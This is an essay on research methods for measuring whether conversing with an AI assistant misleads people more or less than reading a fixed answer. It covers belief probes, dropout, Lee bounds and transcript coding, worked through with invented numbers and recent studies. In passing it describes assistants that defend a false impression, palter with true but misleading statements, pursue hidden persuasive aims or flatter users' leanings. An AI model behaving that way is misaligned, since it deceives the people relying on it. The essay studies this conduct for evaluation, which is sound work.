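Searches in late 2026 found no experiment comparing people who talked with a language model to strangers who read the same conversation. Craig and colleagues did something similar when they showed students recordings of others working with a computer tutor, and older research on tutoring software may contain further examples. The nearest case with a language model involves single answers. In the first of two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answering six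 questions could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash live. In the second, new participants who consulted the AI saw one of three answers it had given to the same question in the first study. This let the researchers control the wording while using genuine answers, but neither study involved conversations.

#### Starting from the same answer

In a common-first-answer design, all participants read the same first answer, such as "No study has found liver damage", and are then randomly assigned to one of two arms. The static arm goes straight to the belief probe, while the interactive arm can first ask the assistant questions. Because both groups start equally misled, any difference at the end comes from the chance to ask. That effect matters most for the supplement reply, and the design also comes closest to how people use an assistant, where a conversation begins with an answer.

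The result depends on how the assistant behaves after the first answer. Suppose the answer shifts belief by 20 points, and 60% of the interactive arm ask nothing, so their shift stays at 20 points. Another 30% ask a practical question, such as what dose to take, and 10% ask whether anyone has studied the liver. The table gives the final shift for each group of askers under the three kinds of assistant discussed earlier, again with invented numbers.

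| Assistant | After a practical question | After the revealing question | Average for the interactive arm | Difference from the static arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken | 10 | 0 | 15 | −5 |
| Silent about the omission | 20 | 0 | 18 | −2 |
| Set on defending the false impression | 30 | 25 | 23.5 | +3.5 |

For example, the honest assistant's average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 15. The honest assistant sometimes notices its mistake while answering a practical question, whereas the silent one mentions the missing fact only when asked. The people, their questions and the first answer are the same in all three rows, but the chance to ask helps in two rows and does harm in the other. A researcher who chose the assistant's instructions after seeing some results could get whichever conclusion they wanted, so researchers need to fix the instructions beforehand and publish them.

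*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes one way to give both groups comparable content. Each participant talked with one of two chatbots about a decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The chatbots had the same instructions, except that one was also told to help the participant "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The researchers also filled in each participant's opening message with a description of the task and the choice they were leaning towards, so conversations started in much the same way. A researcher studying misleading answers could write three sets of instructions and assign them at random.

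An AI assistant may not follow the instructions researchers give it. GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories in most of the conversations where Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had told it to argue for them. Researchers should therefore test their instructions on a sample of likely questions before recruiting participants, and report how often the assistant followed them. To find out whether a particular product is safe, they could instead use the assistant as its developer released it, without special instructions. The result would then apply to that version of the product.

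The design measures the effect of being allowed to ask, which is smaller than the effect of asking. In the honest assistant's row, the chance to ask reduces the average shift by 5 points. Only 40% of people asked a question, so the reduction among them is 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 points. This calculation is valid only if the text box doesn't affect people who leave it empty. It might affect them, for instance if they trust the answer more because they assume a question would have turned up nothing. Dafoe and colleagues point to the same assumption in survey experiments, where a manipulation must affect the outcome only through the belief it is meant to change.

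The experiment is less realistic because the researcher chooses the question that the first answer addresses. Participants who don't plan to take the supplement have little reason to ask about it, so they may ask fewer questions than real buyers would, which would make the measured effects smaller.

A search found no study that gave everyone the same first AI answer and then randomly allowed only some of them to ask questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that came fairly close. Participants saw an answer from an AI called Theta, gave their own answer and could write down a follow-up question they would like to ask. When Theta was wrong, 33.4% of the people who gave the same answer as Theta wrote a question, compared with 67.5% of those who gave a different answer.

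Follow-up questions could help the people convinced by a wrong answer, but they asked about half as often as people who had already rejected it. The missing experiment, in which both groups get the same first answer, should therefore measure belief right after that answer, or at least do so in a separate group, so that the researcher can tell whether the questions came from the people who needed them.

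### Time on task

Conversation usually takes longer than reading, and the extra minutes alone could change beliefs. Researchers have tried to remove this difference in several ways.

Sheen had the control group write a short paragraph explaining their own view of kidney markets. This took about four minutes, as did the conversation with GPT-3.5. The design rules out the possibility that thinking about the subject for four minutes, or rating it twice, was enough to change people's attitudes. But the control group read no arguments, so the comparison measures the effect of a persuasive conversation as a whole and doesn't show whether an article would have been as persuasive.

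Studies can match groups on effort as well as time. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers by either talking with an AI agent or keeping a journal. In the study that ran in October and November 2025, the typical participant wrote about 1,400 words in the agent group and about 1,440 in the journal group. A difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to come from how much they wrote. But the agent group also read the agent's replies, in exchanges of more than a hundred messages, so the groups still differed in how much they read.

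A time limit reduces the differences among people who talk with the AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, conversations had to last between two and a half and four minutes. This keeps a few very long conversations from dominating the result, but it also cuts off people who would have thought of the right question later.

A deeper problem with equalising time is that the conversation itself causes some of the extra minutes. The man spends longer on the supplement because the assistant's reply raises a new question, or because he has to work out how to put his doubt into words. If that extra thought changes his belief, equalising time removes part of the conversation's effect. Sheen hypothesises that conversation changes attitudes for longer because it makes people process arguments actively. An experiment that made readers process the arguments just as actively would remove the effect that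 this hypothesis predicts.

Suppose that reading takes one minute and shifts belief by 10 points, while talking takes nine minutes and shifts it by 18. If readers spend nine minutes rereading the text and making notes, their shift rises to 13. If the researcher stops the conversation after one minute, its shift falls to 11. Conversation's advantage is then 8 points when people take the time they want, 5 points when both groups take nine minutes and 1 point when both take one. The 8-point figure matters to somebody deciding whether an assistant is safe to release, because real users also take the time they want. The other two figures help explain that advantage.

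Equalising the time people spend by design is better than adjusting for it in the statistical analysis. Dafoe and colleagues warn that controlling for something the treatment affects can increase bias, and the format clearly affects how long people spend. Someone who spends nine minutes on a one-sentence reply is either unusually careful or has stepped away, and someone who leaves a conversation after one minute probably doesn't care about the subject. Comparing readers and talkers who spent the same time would therefore compare different kinds of people, even though random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start.

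A better approach is to keep the group that reads at its own speed and add a second reading group that must stay on the page for as long as a typical conversation lasts. In a yoked design, each reader could see the transcript appear message by message at the pace of the original conversation. Keeping people on the page doesn't ensure that they think about the text, so the timed and yoked readers would match the talkers in time spent but not necessarily in attention.

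## Testing beliefs when every conversation is different

Researchers write their belief probes before an experiment starts. With a fixed text, they can base each probe on a sentence that every reader will see. They can't do this with a conversation because they don't yet know what participants will ask or what the AI will reply.

### Claims that never come up

Suppose a text about the supplement leads readers to five false beliefs, and the researcher asks about all five. Readers see every claim and shift 20 points towards each false belief. People who talk with the assistant see only the two claims relevant to their questions. They shift 30 points towards each of those two beliefs and don't shift on the other three.

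$$\text{reading: } \frac{5 \times 20}{5} = 20 \qquad \text{talking: } \frac{2 \times 30 + 3 \times 0}{5} = 12$$

The text looks more misleading, although each claim that came up in conversation had 1.5 times the effect of the same claim in the text. The averages of 20 and 12 correctly measure how far each format spread these five beliefs, but not how convincing a claim is to someone who encounters it.

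Leaving out the claims that never came up can bias the comparison between formats, because participants partly choose which claims they meet and the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned. Suppose half of all participants worry about their livers and would shift 30 points on a claim about the liver, whether they read it or heard it in a conversation. The other half would shift 10 points either way. Readers, who all see the claim, then shift 20 points on average. If only the worried half of the interactive arm asks about the liver, those who meet the claim shift 30 points, and conversation appears to add 10 points even though it made no difference to anyone. If the people who asked were sceptics who would shift only 10 points, conversation would appear to protect people.

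A researcher can avoid this by choosing the claims at random. For each participant, a computer could pick two of the five claims and either put them in a text or instruct the AI to bring them up. The analysis would then compare people by the claims the computer picked for them, even when the AI failed to mention one. The drawback is a less natural conversation, because the AI raises subjects the participant didn't ask about.

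Researchers can also choose a probe that the conversation is bound to reach. *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave the AI a hidden aim for each question a participant might bring and matched the belief statement to that aim, so the AI had a reason to steer towards it. In the experiments on the attacks on Trump and Kirk, Costello and colleagues had a language model summarise each participant's theory and used the summary as the probe. Both methods suit an AI that argues for one conclusion, but they are less useful for testing an ordinary assistant, which may make small mistakes on many subjects.

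Conversations can also create false beliefs that researchers didn't think to test. If the assistant in the example also convinced people of two falsehoods that weren't in the text, at 30 points each, its total effect would be 4 × 30 = 120 points, compared with 100 for the text. The measured average would still be 12. An open question, such as "What did you learn about the supplement?", could reveal some of these beliefs, but people will mention only what comes to mind.

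Even a probe that covers the right claim can change the conversation. If the man has just rated the claim that researchers have tested the supplement's effect on the liver, he may think to ask the assistant whether they have. Someone reading a fixed answer gets the same hint but can't ask a follow-up question. The researcher could hide the probe among unrelated questions, or ask it only afterwards, as Chan and colleagues did with the robbery recording.

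### People who hardly take part

Some people assigned to talk with the AI type "ok" until the study lets them leave. Intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, so it estimates the effect of offering people a conversation, whether or not they engage in it.

Leaving out unengaged participants can make a difference appear where none exists. Suppose 60% of participants are curious about the supplement and 40% are not.

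| Belief shift, in points | Curious (60%) | Not curious (40%) | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| Talking | 20 | 0 | 12 |

An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone as originally assigned, correctly finds that talking misled people slightly less than reading did, by 2 points. If the researcher drops the people who typed almost nothing, only the curious remain in the interactive arm, and talking appears to mislead people more, by 20 points compared with 14 for reading. Dropping the equivalent people from the reading arm would solve the problem, but nobody knows which readers would have typed almost nothing. For this reason, Linegar and colleagues' main analysis of the election warnings included voters who wrote fewer than three messages.

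An engagement test does not bias the comparison between groups if everyone takes it before random assignment. In the British persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues turned away people who failed a short writing task at the start. A researcher comparing reading with talking could do the same, although the results would apply only to people willing to write.

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered Kirk. Costello and colleagues kept these conversations in their main analysis, because dropping them would have excluded people from the conversation groups for something that happened after random assignment. Leaving them out did not substantially change the immediate effects.

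### People who leave

People who quit before the last probe are a harder problem because they leave no final rating to analyse. People tend to quit conversations more often than texts. In the Trump experiment, 32 people (roughly 8% of those assigned) left the debunking dialogue, and nobody left the list of facts. In the Kirk experiment, 28 people left the dialogue and 3 left the list, though about twice as many people were assigned to the dialogue.

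Some participants drop out because the technology fails. In the experiment that compared a conversation with a single tailored message, Costello and colleagues traced 8 of the 26 dropouts to a failed first connection, which meant those participants received no AI message. Excluding those cases, 3.7% still left the conversation, compared with 0.8% for the single message.

Using voice makes this problem worse. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes an experiment with spoken conversations that lost 254 of 870 participants, or 29%. Of these, 107 never opened the web application and another 92 opened it but never had a conversation. The researchers reasonably blame technical trouble. But in an experiment comparing conversation with reading, people with faulty microphones would drop out of only the conversation arm.

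Researchers usually check whether dropout differs between groups, and they tend to find a non-significant result reassuring. In the voice experiment, the test gave p = 0.064, which is weak reassurance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports the same p-value for one group in an experiment on warnings about persuasive chatbots. In that group 11.6% left, compared with 7.9% of the control group. The researchers repeated their analysis without the group and got nearly the same result, which is more informative than the dropout test. Even when dropout rates are identical, the people who remain can differ between groups, because a conversation might drive away sceptics while a text drives away people who dislike reading.

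Researchers can also learn from where people quit a study. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers tested notices about a chatbot's persuasive intent and recorded the last page each person submitted. Of 1,025 people who reached a notice, 5 left while it was on the screen and 10 more left before the chat began, so few people left because of the notices. A researcher comparing formats could use the same record to distinguish people who left on seeing a chat window from people who left halfway through an argument.

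#### Filling in and bounding the missing ratings

One remedy for dropout is to assume that people who left ended with the belief they started with. Costello and colleagues did this for both attacks, and Hackenburg and colleagues did it as a check on their political experiments, in which 1.7% to 3.5% of participants left after assignment. This is cautious when researchers want to show that a conversation works. It is less cautious when they want to know whether a conversation misleads people, because someone who was convinced by the third message and then left would count as unaffected.

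Lee bounds avoid guessing individual ratings. The method removes people from the group that lost fewer, until both groups have kept the same share, and does so in the two most extreme ways. Suppose chance assigns 100 people to each arm. All 100 readers finish, of whom 20 shift by 0 points, 60 by 10 and 20 by 20, for an average of 10. Only 80 of the talkers finish, with an average shift of 15. The researcher removes 20 readers, first those who shifted most and then those who shifted least:

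$$\frac{20 \times 0 + 60 \times 10}{80} = 7.5 \qquad \frac{60 \times 10 + 20 \times 20}{80} = 12.5$$

The advantage of talking therefore lies between 15 − 12.5 = 2.5 points and 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points, whoever the missing people were. This holds only if everyone who would finish the conversation would also finish the text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) states the equivalent assumption for an experiment with written briefings, where 85% of people who got the briefings on strategy finished, compared with 92% of the others. The assumption is harder to defend when comparing a text with a conversation, because some people who find a long article dull would happily chat.

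In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue's significant advantages over the list remain across the bounds, even after allowing for sampling error. In the Trump experiment, the dialogue also has an advantage across the bounds, but after allowing for sampling error, the range includes no advantage. The Kirk experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the dialogue beat the list.

### Following a belief from turn to turn

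Rating a belief only before and after a conversation can miss most of what happened in between. Suppose the man rates the claim that researchers have tested the supplement at 40 before the conversation, 62 after the assistant's first reply, 66 after its second, and 30 after he asks who ran the tests. His rating falls 10 points from start to finish, so the conversation looks harmless. The ratings in between show that the first reply misled him and that his question undid the effect.

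For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of this kind from 255 English-speaking people in the United States between January and May 2026. Each person had one conversation with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Participants first rated a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the statement if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Most conversations had four turns, and participants rated the statement again after every AI message and at the end. Some groups discussed a decision in their own lives or talked aloud. Ratings in all of these groups moved significantly further than in a control group that discussed unrelated topics, although the control group had only nine people.

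The researchers used an algorithm to sort the 84 people who had discussed the social media statement into two groups, based on their sequences of ratings. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The 40 in the other ended about 44 points closer, moving most in the early turns and then part of the way back.

An average would have made it look as if everyone moved a moderate distance, when almost nobody did. But the algorithm sorts people into two groups whether or not two distinct types exist, and Moore and colleagues say that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall. The drift back may mean that people reconsidered, or it may be a statistical effect, because someone who gives an unusually extreme rating will tend to give a milder one next. The statements were mostly matters of opinion, so the ratings can't show when a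 false belief formed or whether a question corrected it.

If the early movement holds for factual claims, people who read only the first reply might end up further from the truth than people who keep talking. Testing that would require giving both groups the same first answer.

#### The cost of interrupting

Answering the same question after every message can change the conversation. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated ratings may encourage people to settle on an answer. The risk is greater in the supplement example, because repeatedly asking the man whether researchers have tested the supplement reminds him to ask the AI this, which could cause the correction the study is trying to detect.

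A researcher could interrupt each person once, after a randomly chosen turn, to ask what they believe. If the researcher interrupted a different 100 people after each of four turns, the four averages would show how the group's belief changed over time, but not how any one person's belief changed. Adding a group with no interruptions would show whether being asked once changes the final belief.

Researchers can avoid interrupting the conversation by reading the messages for signs of belief. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) does this with conversations between people and chatbots. It marks each message by whether it endorses a delusion, then uses a statistical model to estimate how much each side influences the other. The chatbots' influence on people lasted about nine messages, while people's influence on the chatbots lasted about four. The method works when people state their beliefs, as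 those with delusions often do, but if a man only asks about the dose, his messages don't show whether he thinks scientists have tested the supplement.

Simulated participants would also solve the problem, since a language model playing a participant can answer any number of probes without affecting a real person. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary models make poor stand-ins. Their simulated beliefs shifted more when a persuader only repeated that the statement was true or false than when GPT-5 gave reasons. The researchers' own simulation, which tracks several linked beliefs and updates them after each message, did not have this flaw, and another language model judged its conversations about as human-like as real ones. Yet when the researchers matched simulations to real people with the same starting beliefs, its predictions were hardly better than those of the ordinary models.

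### Testing again later

Testing people again days or months later shows which beliefs last, and this can change how the formats compare. In the 2025 British experiments, conversation's advantage over a static message had mostly disappeared after a month. In contrast, the false memories produced by Chan and colleagues' generative police chatbot were about as numerous after a week as they were at first.

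In their later study of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. If a 3-point difference between reading and talking shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.4 points, and detecting it would take about 51 times as many participants as detecting the original difference (1 / 0.14²). A delayed test that finds no difference between formats is therefore usually weak evidence that none remains.

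Some participants don't answer follow-up surveys, and those who do may differ between groups. A month after the Kirk experiment, 86% of the people who had the debunking dialogue answered the follow-up, compared with 82% of the others. In the dialogue group, those who answered believed somewhat less in a cover-up than those who didn't, while in the other groups those who answered believed in it more. This would make the dialogue look more effective than it was.

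Costello and colleagues corrected for dropout by giving more weight to returning participants who resembled those who hadn't come back. A participant with a one in two chance of returning, for example, would count as two people. With the weights, the dialogue's lasting effect on general conspiracy beliefs shrank from 3.33 points to 2.34 and was no longer significant (p = 0.16). The weights can only correct for differences the researchers had measured.

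Delayed tests of misleading answers also raise an ethical problem. To find out whether a false belief about a supplement lasts a month, the researcher has to leave it uncorrected that long. Using invented products reduces the danger because nobody can buy them, but people may care less about an invented product and forget what they read about it sooner.

### Coding the transcripts

Because each conversation is different, researchers have to work out afterwards what the AI told each person. Usually, a language model first lists every checkable claim in the transcript, and a model that can search the web then rates the accuracy of each one. Hackenburg and colleagues processed 466,769 claims this way, rating each from 0 to 100 and counting anything above 50 as accurate. Researchers can also use the list to see which of the five probed claims came up in each conversation.

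Researchers check the model by having people code a sample of the same material. Professional fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's, so both tended to rank the same claims high or low. But two measures can correlate without matching. If a person counted 3, 6 and 9 claims in three conversations and the model counted 6, 12 and 18, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the model counted twice as many each time. That error would matter little if it affected both formats equally. If the model overcounted only in short chat messages, it would create a false difference in claim dose between talking and reading, so researchers should check each format separately.

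For yes-or-no judgements, researchers can report the share of cases in which coders agree, but a high share may be less impressive than it looks. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark which of seven persuasion strategies appeared in each sentence the AI wrote. They also recruited 176 people to code 300 of the sentences, with about ten people judging each one, and compared the model with the majority. The two agreed in 91.75% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

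$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad 0.62 = \frac{0.9175 - p_e}{1 - p_e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_e \approx 0.78$$

The coders would thus have agreed in about 78% of cases by chance. That figure is high because most strategies are absent from most sentences, so two coders who nearly always answered "no" would nearly always agree. The coding is good enough to compare averages across hundreds of conversations, but it would misclassify many individual sentences.

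Coding each statement for accuracy will miss paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, and human judges agree poorly on which true statements mislead. Only a belief probe can show what the man concluded from "No study has found liver damage", because the transcript shows only that he read it.

### Repeating the experiment

Anyone can repeat an experiment with a fixed text by giving the same text to new people. Repeating an experiment with conversations requires the same AI, and most experiments use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and which the developer can update or withdraw at any time.

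In the 2025 British experiments, the gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gap between GPT-4o's conversations and its static messages. A researcher who repeated the study with "GPT-4o" after an update could therefore see a change larger than the effect of the format. Publishing the instructions doesn't remove the problem. Costello and colleagues printed theirs in full, but those for the Trump experiment include a line of made-up code, with terms such as "LincolnMode". They never tested that line's effect, and another model might respond to it quite differently. In the Kirk experiment the model could also search the web, and search results change from day to day.

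A model's replies also vary randomly, because it chooses each word from several likely ones. The man might ask the same question twice and read "No study has found liver damage" the first time and "Nobody has studied this" the second. A setting called temperature controls how freely the model picks less likely words, and researchers can reduce the randomness by setting it to zero. The conversations will still differ, because participants write different things.

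A fixed text is easier to repeat, but it may be a poor sample of what the model writes. Suppose the assistant gives a misleading reply 70% of the time and a candid one 30% of the time. If the misleading reply shifts belief by 20 points and the candid one by 0, the average shift over many replies is 14 points. A researcher who shows every reader the same misleading reply will measure 20, and could conclude that conversation protects people when the difference comes from the choice of text. Generating a fresh reply for each reader, or drawing at random from a hundred saved ones, makes the comparison fair.

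Researchers can make conversation studies easier to repeat by using an open model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and keeping a copy of it. But most people talk to hosted assistants, which may behave differently. Whichever model they use, researchers can record its exact version, settings and instructions and, with participants' consent, publish the transcripts. Other researchers can then recode the claims, or show the same conversations to new readers in a yoked design, even after the developer withdraws the model.
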